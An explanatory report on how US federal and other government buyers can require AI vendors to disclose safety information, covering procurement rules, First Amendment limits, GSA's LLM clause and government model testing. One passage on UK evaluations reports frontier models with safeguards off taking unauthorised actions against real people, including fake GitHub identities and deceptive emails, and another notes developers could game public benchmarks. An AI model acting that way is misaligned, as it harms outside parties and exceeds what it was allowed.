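# Government purchasing conditions that require AI vendors to disclose safety information

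## How governments buy AI, and what they can ask a vendor to disclose

Governments buy artificial intelligence much as they buy other software. An agency works out what it needs, invites offers, picks a vendor and signs a contract. It can ask the vendor for information about the product and decline to buy if the vendor refuses. A disclosure condition is a term that makes the sale depend on the vendor providing specified information. For an AI system, this might be test results, a list of known weaknesses, or an assessment of how dangerous the model is.

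Governments attached disclosure conditions to technology purchases before they bought AI. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires US federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use, and vendors that want to sell to them must document that their products comply. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, the procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) recounts how other public and corporate buyers began asking for the same documents, until vendors found it cheaper to make every product accessible than to maintain a separate product line for federal agencies.

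Tillipman expects similar leverage over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A 2026 executive order invites these companies to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licence. Tillipman argues that agencies do not need a licensing power because they can make participation a condition of purchase, and the major developers already sell to them. How far agencies may go depends partly on purchasing law and partly on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make a company speak.

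### The steps of a federal purchase

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal buying. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023), an agency first settles its requirements. If it needs a new contract worth more than $25,000, it then normally posts a solicitation, or invitation to compete, on a government website. The solicitation states what the agency wants, how and by when vendors must respond, and how the agency will compare offers. Agencies can also order from the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of vendors that the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, has already put under contract. A condition that GSA writes into its solicitation for the schedule therefore applies to every vendor that wants a place in the catalogue.

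The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.3* (2026), which covers competitive negotiated purchases, gives officials broad discretion over what they compare, though they must always consider quality and nearly always price. They must state in the solicitation every factor that will affect the award and its relative importance, then judge proposals on those factors alone. An agency that cares about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks must therefore say so before offers arrive. It cannot later mark a vendor down for leaving out test results that no stated factor covered. The agency may keep its rating method to itself, so a vendor may know that its test results count without knowing which results the agency would consider good.

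An agency can make disclosure a minimum requirement, which rules out vendors that don't disclose, or it can give vendors credit for disclosure when comparing proposals. Tillipman calls the first a floor and the second a discriminator. The two correspond roughly to two methods in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.1*. Under "lowest price technically acceptable", the agency checks each proposal against fixed minimums and takes the cheapest one that passes, without ranking them on quality. Under the tradeoff process, it may pay more for a better proposal if it documents why the benefit is worth the extra money. Outside the Defense Department, officials must avoid the lowest-price method as far as practicable when they are mainly buying information technology or cybersecurity services, which probably pushes much AI buying towards tradeoffs. A tradeoff purchase can still include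 minimums. For example, an agency might require a test report from every vendor and give extra credit for reassuring results.

Tillipman thinks a scored preference is often more powerful than a requirement at first, because vendors adjust to it before anyone announces a mandate. She also thinks it tends to become a requirement later. Her precedents come from information security. FedRAMP, the federal security review for cloud services, started as White House guidance, quickly became a requirement in practice and later went into statute. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for defence contractors followed a similar path, although industry pushback narrowed it and slowed it for years. These two precedents make the same path plausible for AI testing, but they are little help in predicting how long it would take.

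In a negotiated purchase, the agency can discuss proposals with vendors after reading them. Officials may not reveal one vendor's technical solution to another or share information that would compromise a vendor's intellectual property. A developer will want to know this before handing over unpublished test reports. Before awarding the contract, the agency must also find the vendor "responsible", meaning fit and able to perform. Tillipman suggests that a contracting officer (the official with authority to sign) could also consider the vendor's participation in government model testing at this stage, when it is relevant to security or performance.

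After award, the vendor's answers can become contractual promises. A clause may require the vendor to report incidents or to sign an attestation, a statement that it or its product meets a requirement. The standard acceptance terms for commercial products are based on the assumption that the government will rely on the seller's assurances. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 12.4*, that assumption is generally appropriate for noncomplex products, but other inspection procedures are allowed when the product is complex or its use is critical. A frontier model would seem to qualify for those procedures, though the subpart does not mention AI.

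The company that signs with the agency often did not train the model. It may be a cloud platform, a reseller, or an integrator that has built the model into a larger product. To bind the developer, the agency needs a flow-down, a contract term that the main contractor must also impose on its suppliers. For commercial subcontracts, the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires only a fixed list of flow-down clauses, and agencies may add to it only as needed to reflect statutes specific to them. FindLaw's *52.244-6 Subcontracts for Commercial Items* (2025) reproduces an older edition of the list, which lets the contractor pass down a minimal number of additional clauses to meet its own obligations. The official version, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.244-6 Subcontracts for Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025), counts transfers between a contractor's subsidiaries as subcontracts,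 so routing a sale through an affiliate does not by itself avoid the clause.

Contractors also have their own reasons to press suppliers. A contractor that certifies compliance may be liable under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims on government money, if a fault in its AI supply chain makes the certification false. Tillipman points out that a developer that never signs a federal contract may still face federal demands through its customer's terms.

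As a last step, the government can terminate a contract for commercial products for cause if the vendor breaches it. Unless the breach is late delivery, the contracting officer must first send the vendor a notice and give it a chance to fix the problem. After terminating, the government may buy a similar product elsewhere and charge the vendor for the extra cost. The government can also terminate for its own convenience when there has been no breach, but it must then pay for the share of the work done, plus charges that the vendor can show resulted from the termination. A vendor that accepts a disclosure clause and later refuses to comply could therefore lose the sale and have to pay the extra cost of a replacement.

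The government is rewriting much of this text. In 2025 the FAR Council, which issues the regulation, published model replacements. Agencies adopted them through class deviations, which authorise departures from the standard rules for a whole class of contracts before formal rulemaking. At GSA, Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, told buyers to use the new text for negotiated purchases from November 3, 2025. Mondaq's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking To Implement FAR Overhaul* describes a plan to revise the whole regulation through 12 proposed rules. The batch on negotiated purchases, commercial products and subcontracts came out on September 18, 2026, with comments due on October 19, according to the National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026). The requirement to announce evaluation factors in advance seems likely to survive.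 Koses lists the statutes behind it among those the new text keeps, and agencies must still evaluate proposals on the factors in the solicitation, according to DAU's *Contracting by Negotiation*, a defence training guide to the overhauled rules.

### What a frontier developer knows about its models

Some of a developer's safety information is factual and covers how it built the model. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training data, including its general sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Other information describes what the company intends to do. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) notes that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and that New York's RAISE Act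 imposes similar duties. A developer will also have records of incidents and descriptions of its safeguards.

Governments can also ask vendors about testing. An evaluation result is the outcome of a defined test, such as a score on a cyberattack task. The underlying material includes the prompts, the scoring rules and transcripts of what the model did. Developers publish part of this in a system card, a report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Some of the rest has to stay private for the test to remain useful. Tillipman, who criticizes secret standards, accepts confidential testing because developers could game a benchmark almost immediately once its prompts and scoring rubrics were public.

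A risk rating, unlike an evaluation result, is a judgment that places a model in a category of danger on a stated scale. If a model breaks into 12 of 40 simulated computer networks in a test, "12 of 40" is the evaluation result, and "high cyber risk" would be a risk rating. Two competent teams could rate the same result differently, because each must decide whether 12 is a lot, whether the simulated networks resemble real ones, how much the model would add to what a human attacker can already do, and whether to count the safeguards on the finished product.

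Evaluation results also depend on choices, such as which networks to use, which tools to give the model and how many attempts to allow. But the tester can record those choices, and another laboratory can repeat the test. The distinction between a result and a rating also weakens if the rating follows a mechanical scale. If an agency defines "high" as any score above 10 out of 40, the rating only restates the score, and whoever set the threshold made the judgment.

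Under the 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Tillipman describes this designation as closer to a risk label than a seal of approval. A buyer could instead ask the vendor to rate the model.

### Four requests a buyer might make

An agency that wants a coding assistant built on a frontier model but is worried about the model's hacking ability could make any of these requests.

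| Request | What the vendor must do | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hand over test reports that it already has | The agency, in confidence |
| B | Run a test that the agency names, and report the score | The agency |
| C | Rate its own model on the agency's risk scale | The agency |
| D | Publish the rating under its own name, and adopt any corrections the agency makes | The public |

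Under request A, the developer gives the agency reports it already wrote for its own purposes, so it doesn't have to run new tests or form new opinions. Under request B, the developer has to report a result it may not already have, on a test it did not choose and might consider a poor one, but the result is still a number rather than an opinion.

Request C requires the vendor to rate its product on the agency's scale, even if the vendor thinks the scale confuses a model's raw capability with the danger of the finished product. Request D also makes the statement public and lets the agency overrule the vendor on its content. If the vendor rates its model "moderate" and the agency thinks "high" is right, the vendor must publish "high" as its own rating. An agency could use any of the four requests as a minimum requirement for a purchase, a factor in scoring bids, or a clause that applies during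 the contract.

### Compelled speech and the three standards of review

The First Amendment forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. This freedom includes the right not to speak, and courts generally disfavour compelled speech, which is speech that the government forces a person or company to make. Congressional Digest's *Regulating Commercial Speech* cites *West Virginia Board of Education v. Barnette*, the 1943 case about compulsory flag salutes in schools, in which the Supreme Court called this protection a "fixed star in our constitutional constellation". Companies can also invoke the protection. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that a government regulates a company's speech when it compels the company to publish information about its products.

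The outcome of a challenge can depend on which of three main tests the court applies. Courts usually start with strict scrutiny when a law dictates what someone must say. Under this test, the government has to show that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests", and it rarely succeeds.

The *Central Hudson* test, named after a 1980 case about a utility's advertising, is an intermediate standard for commercial speech. The Supreme Court ties that category to "the proposal of a commercial transaction", and advertising is the obvious example. A court asks whether the government's interest is "substantial", whether the regulation "directly advances" it, and whether the regulation is "not more extensive than is necessary to serve that interest". A disclosure rule can pass, but the government may have to explain why a narrower rule would not have been enough.

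The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. It lets the government require disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", provided they are "reasonably related" to a substantial government interest and not "unjustified or unduly burdensome". Courts that apply the test uphold most disclosure laws, but judges disagree about how far it applies beyond misleading advertising.

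A court may also apply none of the three tests if it treats the law as regulating conduct and only incidentally burdening speech. It then asks only whether the law is a rational way to address the problem. The Congressional Research Service cautions that conduct and speech can be hard to tell apart, and that the Supreme Court has not often upheld laws on this ground.

These tests fit most naturally where the government acts as a regulator, as with SB 53, which applies to frontier developers whether or not they sell anything to California. A buyer seems to be in a different position, because any large customer can ask a supplier for test reports, and a supplier that doesn't want to provide them can turn down the business. The purchasing rules sometimes treat the government like any other buyer too. After a termination for cause, for example, the government's rights include the remedies open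 to "any buyer in the marketplace".

Tillipman doubts that the comparison holds, since the government is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to federal business. She points to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose contract dispute with the government led in 2026 to a supply chain risk designation and an order that the whole government stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both, but other developers had by then seen what might happen if they refused. The unconstitutional conditions doctrine covers bargains of this sort. It bars the government from making a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even when it could have withheld the benefit altogether.

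## What AI purchasing rules make vendors disclose

Whether a purchase raises that constitutional problem depends first on what the government demands. Federal buyers already require AI vendors to hand over documents about their models. Since October 2026, GSA has also required notice of certain changes and reserved a right to run its own tests. Most of these duties resemble request A, in which the vendor gives an agency material the vendor already has. The White House wrote its current disclosure rules to keep political bias out of government AI, and GSA wrote its contract clause mainly to protect government data. Neither wrote its rules to measure dangerous capabilities, so an agency worried about a model's hacking ability learns less from them than it might expect.

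### The budget office's memos

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets purchasing policy for federal agencies through numbered memos. These memos bind only the agencies, so a vendor is not bound by a policy until an agency writes it into a solicitation or contract.

OMB issued its first detailed memo on buying AI, M-24-18, in 2024 under President Biden. It directed agencies to obtain enough information from vendors, including about training data and testing, to manage the risks of systems that could affect people's rights or safety. An earlier OMB memo on the use of AI, M-24-10, had encouraged agencies buying generative AI to require the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OMB's concerns included discriminatory, misleading, unsafe and deceptive outputs.

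In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22, which puts more weight on competition, data rights, American suppliers and avoiding vendor lock-in. Agencies still need safety information under a companion memo, M-25-21, which requires an impact assessment for "high-impact" uses of AI. They often need the vendor's help to complete it. But the requirement depends on how the agency uses the system. An agency that uses a frontier model to draft press releases would probably not need an assessment, even if the model is very good at breaking into networks.

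### The "unbiased AI" order

The more specific disclosure rules come from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. It covers large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and coding assistants, and lets agencies buy only those that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Ideological neutrality means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

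OMB implemented the order on December 11, 2025, with memo M-26-04. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that the memo covers both existing and new contracts. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) explains that agencies must require vendors to supply enough information for the agency to judge whether the product complies.

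The memo sets a minimum that agencies must request in every LLM purchase. The vendor has to provide its acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses, and a model, system or data card. It also has to provide guidance for users and a way for them to report bad outputs. Frontier developers generally have all of this ready because they provide it to their commercial customers.

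An agency that wants more detail may request further items, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it sees a user's question), the developer's evaluation results and information about its red teaming. The developer may never have published this material. These requests still serve the two principles, though. An evaluation that compares a model's answers to matched questions about two political parties is plainly relevant to neutrality, while a test of whether the model can help make a pathogen is not.

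Under the executive order, a developer can meet the duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. OMB is to avoid requiring disclosure of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where practicable. If a vendor refuses to provide the minimum documents, the agency lacks the evidence it needs to buy. The order also calls for contract terms that make the vendor pay to decommission a model if the agency terminates the contract because the vendor broke the principles and had a reasonable time to fix the problem.

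### GSA's first draft

GSA was the agency best placed to put these policies into contracts. In August 2025 it added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its schedule, from which federal, state and local governments can buy (FedScoop, *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*). In March 2026, soon after the government's break with Anthropic, it released draft clause 552.239-7001. Hayes, Shirley and Timm (2026), lawyers at Burr & Forman, considered it the most comprehensive attempt so far to define contractors' obligations when they use AI in federal work.

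GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contractors to name, within 30 days after award, every AI system they used to perform the contract. Contractors also had to disclose whether anyone had modified a system to fit a "non-U.S. federal government or commercial compliance or regulatory framework". Read literally, this covers changes made to comply with California's laws as well as foreign ones.

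On request, the contractor had to supply documents that showed compliance. The list was long:

- system cards or equivalent documentation;
- the system's decision-making processes, logic and operational parameters;
- the methods used to test for breaches of the Unbiased AI Principles;
- known biases, limitations and performance metrics;
- anything else the government needed to evaluate the system's "performance, risks, and effectiveness" and complete its impact assessment.

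The last item looks broad enough to cover a cyberattack evaluation, but an opening phrase limited the whole list to "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". A developer might have had to produce an unpublished test report, if the report counted as "commercial" documentation, but apparently would have had nothing to produce if it had never run the test. The draft was therefore a broad version of request A. It came with a promise that the government would keep confidential documents to itself unless a specific legal requirement obliged it to release them.

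Besides reviewing documents, GSA reserved the right to run automated assessments at any time, using benchmarks of its own choosing that covered bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors. The contractor had to provide the tools for this but had no right to see the benchmarks. Such testing can give an agency the number it would seek under request B without requiring the vendor to state anything. But the draft allowed tests of the system "as deployed and configured for government users", meaning with its safeguards on, so a model with strong hacking skills could score low if it had a good filter. That score may be the right one for a buyer interested only in the finished product, but it is little help in judging what an attacker could do after getting past the filter.

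The draft also let the parties renegotiate some paragraphs for an individual order, including those on data rights, privacy and notice of changes, but not those on documentation or government testing.

Much of the industry's anger was about other terms. The draft banned AI components that non-US entities had manufactured, developed or controlled. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of federal contractors, replied that even American companies rely on foreign developers, international training data and open-source components from around the world. The draft also barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies, an issue close to the one in the Anthropic dispute.

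### The June revision

GSA published a second version of the clause on June 17, 2026. According to its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA sought comments before deciding between a deviation and formal rulemaking. The new version narrowed the clause from AI systems in general to LLMs that process government data, and replaced the ban on foreign components with criteria for foreign control.

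The revised clause would also have applied to the companies behind the contractor. Contractors would have to identify the LLMs they used and the entities that developed, operated, integrated or supported them, according to OrangeSlices AI's *GSA Proposes New AI Rules for Government Contractors*. Each of four supply-chain roles, including "LLM Developer", would have its own flow-down clause. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties would bind companies that had never signed the main contract. A frontier developer whose model reached the government through a reseller would have been directly subject to the rules.

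GSA made concessions to contractors at the same time. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, capped the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs, and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. The trade-secret exemption could matter a good deal for safety testing, since a developer might plausibly claim its prompts, scoring rubrics and methods for drawing out a model's abilities as trade secrets.

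The bias provisions, however, became more detailed. The June text prohibited contractors from introducing partisan or ideological bias through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other configuration. The Business Software Alliance wanted GSA to limit these duties to commercially reasonable efforts and to recognise that developers and government customers share responsibility for how a model behaves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other civil-society groups also made the "unbiased AI" requirements one of their main objections.

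Contractors disagreed about how much was still wrong with the rule. The Professional Services Council (PSC), a contractors' association, welcomed the stronger intellectual property protection for contractors and the move to risk-based screening for foreign ownership. But PSC (2026) called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, so a contractor may have no agreement with its developer and no way to impose a term on it. Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

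### The clause in force

GSA issued the final clause on September 28, 2026, as a class deviation, and it took effect on October 19. Formal rulemaking will follow. The clause applies when the government buys a product in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it. It would clearly cover an agency's coding assistant. The clause is automatically removed from the contract if a company only uses an LLM in its own back office, or if the LLM is incidental to the product, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

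The table sets out the main disclosure duties that federal LLM vendors now face.

| What the vendor must disclose | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's minimum: acceptable use policy, model, system or data card, user guidance, feedback channel | When an agency buys an LLM | The agency |
| OMB's further items, such as red teaming, evaluation results and system prompts | If the agency requests them | The agency |
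| GSA clause: documentation and testing methods tied to the Unbiased AI Principles | On request | The government |
| GSA clause: changes made to the model for foreign governments | After the contractor's due diligence | The government |
| GSA clause: a material change, such as adding or replacing an LLM | 30 calendar days beforehand | The government |
| GSA clause: a model provider's decision to retire a model | Within 5 business days of the provider's notice | The government |
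| GSA clause: a material change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or degrades performance | Within 7 calendar days | The government |
| GSA clause: a material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of actual knowledge | The contracting officer |
| GSA clause: a security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily until resolved | The contracting officer, with a report to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA |

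Most of the deadlines in the GSA rows come from Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Some incident reports vendors already file under other federal cybersecurity rules can satisfy the clause if the contracting officer gets them at the same time.

GSA replaced most of the "unbiased AI" language with a requirement that contractors use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from Tillipman's reaction. But Will notes that contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods tied to the principles on request, even though GSA cut the list of principles. A contractor that receives such a request will presumably have to consult the executive order and OMB's memo to find out what to document.

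The final text also keeps the government's right to test models. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government can assess a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The quoted text doesn't define safety or name a test for it. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could label content "ideological" to reject a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter text leaves less room for this, though an official could still use "objectivity" to pressure a company.

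The duty to report weaker safeguards is closer to what a safety-minded buyer would want, because it requires the vendor to disclose changes in a model's behaviour that the government might not otherwise notice. But it doesn't establish how dangerous the model was to begin with. If the vendor replaces the model that breaks into 12 of 40 simulated networks with one that breaks into 20 and has the same safeguards, performance has improved and there are no weaker safeguards to report. The vendor would have to give notice of the replacement, but that duty doesn't require it to mention the score. The vendor also makes the first judgment about whether a change is "material", the term used in the clause as quoted by FedScoop.

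Incident reporting is similarly limited. Vendors must report an incident only if it may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. If a model attacked an outside company's computers during a test without putting government data at risk, the vendor would probably not have to report it.

GSA narrowed the disclosure of outside modifications to those made for foreign governments. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a contractor must disclose whether anyone configured the model at a foreign government's request or to comply with foreign requirements. Changes made to comply with the EU's AI Act would count, but changes made for California law no longer seem to. This is a factual question about how the company built or configured the product, but a developer that ships one model worldwide may struggle to tell which design choices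 it made for which government.

For systems that reason in steps, search for documents or act as agents, the clause also gives the government a summary of the steps the system records. MeriTalk notes that GSA did not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. This limit is sensible, since developers can't yet reliably supply one.

### Who holds the information

The final clause binds first the contractor, which must pass the requirements on to suppliers that design, develop, deploy or operate the LLM, but only if those suppliers handle government data. Nvidia had urged this limit during the summer, when its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

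That principle makes sense for protecting data, but it works badly for safety information, because the model's developer usually has that information. If a cloud company hosts a frontier model on its own servers and the developer never handles what federal users type, the mandatory flow-down may not reach the developer, even though the developer ran the cyberattack tests. Legal 500 warns contractors that they may depend on a model provider for information about system changes, incidents and foreign modifications, and advises them to write those duties into their supplier agreements. Whether a reseller could get such terms from a frontier developer would depend on the reseller's bargaining power.

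*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that contractors need not pass down the rules on origin and foreign control for a fully open model, whose architecture, weights, code and data are all public. The exception doesn't cover models with public weights but private training data. This distinction makes some sense because a buyer can inspect how a developer made a fully open model but can't learn from weights alone what went into the training.

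A contractor can show compliance through flow-down terms, records of its due diligence and attestations from subcontractors. An agency may therefore receive a supplier's signed assurance instead of the test report it hoped for.

### What happens to a vendor that refuses

A company seeking a new place on GSA's schedule will have to accept the clause if it covers the company's product. GSA plans to include the clause in a revision of the schedule set for November 6, 2026, and to amend existing holders' contracts through mass modifications. According to National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026), which was written about the March draft, holders normally get 60 days to accept such a modification. Contracting officers can grant exceptions but rarely do, and GSA can decline to extend the contract of a vendor that hasn't accepted. A vendor that refuses might therefore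 lose its whole schedule contract, including sales unrelated to AI.

Individual officials have more discretion over contracts outside the schedule. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets contracting officers add new terms to existing contracts with "appropriate consideration", meaning the government must give something in return.

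If a vendor accepts the clause and later withholds a document, the government can suspend use of the model "at any time", according to the final text quoted by FedScoop. The June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems, so GSA made the suspension terms harsher after hearing from industry. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor may also owe decommissioning costs of up to 25 percent of the affected order. The cap is somewhat reassuring for a large developer, but suspension is probably the stronger threat because an agency can use it without first proving a breach.

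The clause also overrides the vendor's own commercial terms, so a developer could not use its standard terms to keep test documents secret or forbid customers from benchmarking the product if those terms conflict with the clause. Mondaq (2026) expects the industry to keep objecting to the override.

### Defence contracts

The Defense Department buys AI under its own rules, and its recent policy has focused on how it may use models. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. This language limits a vendor's power to restrict how the department uses its model but does not require the vendor to disclose what the model can do.

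Congress came closer to addressing AI safety in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act directs the Defense Department to develop physical and cyber security requirements for its AI contractors, which are meant to stop adversaries from stealing or tampering with models. It also directs the department to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. That framework could later give the department a standard list of test results to demand from vendors, but the act leaves the department to write it and does not itself require vendors to share the results of dangerous-capability tests as a condition of sale.

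### State, local and foreign buyers

California's approach relies more on what vendors declare about their own policies. In Executive Order N-5-26, Governor Gavin Newsom directed state agencies to develop recommendations for certifications in which AI vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against harms including illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Such a certification would describe what a company does to prevent harm but would not necessarily include any results.

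Cities and counties rarely have the staff to write AI purchasing terms from scratch. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that San José brought together, gives them a template called the AI FactSheet. The vendor fills in what its system is for, what data it was trained and tested on, how well it performs, and under what conditions it performs poorly. The vendor returns the form to the local agency, which decides whether to require it for purchase and how to handle blank answers. The form suits a system with one job, such as reading licence plates, because the vendor can state an error rate for that job. It is harder to complete for a general-purpose model, whose performance and risks vary with the task.

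The EU's model contract clauses for buying AI, which are optional for public bodies, require suppliers of high-risk systems to provide technical documentation and instructions, largely as the AI Act already does. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, whether or not they sell to a government. The British government's procurement note on AI suggests questions for buyers to ask bidders, including whether they used AI to write the bid and whether AI forms part of the service. These sample questions cover far less about a model's capabilities than OMB's list does.

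### Results of dangerous-capability tests

None of these purchasing rules requires a vendor to submit results from dangerous-capability tests before a sale. These tests measure, for example, whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or help someone build a biological weapon. The federal programme for testing frontier models before release under the 2026 executive order is voluntary and separate from these contract terms.

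A buyer may still get some dangerous-capability test results, because OMB's minimum includes a model, system or data card, and frontier developers often report cyber and biological evaluations in their system cards. But the developer chooses what goes into the card. A card that omits a bad result, or includes no dangerous-capability tests at all, can still satisfy the minimum. The requirement also adds little when the card is already on the company's website, and would make more difference with a developer that doesn't publish one.

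GSA's clause also has a timing problem, because its duties begin only once there is a contract, which is too late to help an agency choose between vendors. An agency that wants the information sooner has to ask for it in the solicitation, for example by making request A of every company that bids to supply the coding assistant. OMB's list of further items is a partial precedent, because it already includes red teaming and evaluation results that a federal buyer may request. Those requests concern political bias, so the agency would have to extend them to hacking and would need a reason connected to its purchase.

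## How far buyers can check what vendors tell them

An agency that receives a vendor's test reports still has to decide whether to believe them. Few agencies could repeat a cyberattack evaluation, because, as Tillipman points out, purchasing teams generally lack the expertise, test environments and classified threat information. Agencies therefore have to rely on tests by another part of the government, on an outside auditor, or on the vendor's fear of penalties for a false statement.

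### The government's own tests

The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and tests frontier models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical-weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Five developers have agreed to give CAISI access to models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026.

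CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary customer would struggle to get that kind of access. The first draft of GSA's clause, for example, allowed tests of the product only as configured for government users.

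British evaluations suggest why access to models with safeguards switched off matters. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave two frontier models internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards during evaluations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours, so 19 overstates the number of separate problems. A buyer testing the finished product with its filters on might have seen none of these actions.

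NIST's announcement gives a figure of 40 evaluations but does not list the models, tests or findings, so an agency choosing a coding assistant can't look up how the products it is considering performed. Several of the evaluations may also concern the same model.

CAISI is linked to federal purchasing through a memorandum it signed with GSA in March 2026 to support evaluation on USAi, the platform where agencies try out and adopt AI tools. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes the memorandum's purpose as establishing approaches to evaluating AI systems. That sounds more like help with methods than a promise to share what CAISI has learned about a particular model. Developers might also object if CAISI passed confidential pre-release results to an agency negotiating prices with them.

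The government is also building tests that developers have not had a chance to train on. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July NIST announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data. The data company Scale AI, in partnership with CAISI, developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that they were generally around 50 percent accurate, with the best reaching 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, scoring well because the questions are familiar. An accurately reported score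 on a public benchmark can therefore still mislead a buyer.

CAISI's position has weakened since May. About a week after the June executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, though testing continued internally. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* worry that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the center more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British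 counterpart's.

An agency could still benefit from unpublished tests if CAISI shared the results with it. But the agency would be relying on an office without permanent legal standing, and the vendor and its competitors would have little chance to point out mistakes.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump set up a second route to testing on June 2, 2026, in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework for giving the government up to 30 days of early access to models. Under the framework, developers could also ask whether a model meets the threshold and help choose the trusted partners that get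 it next.

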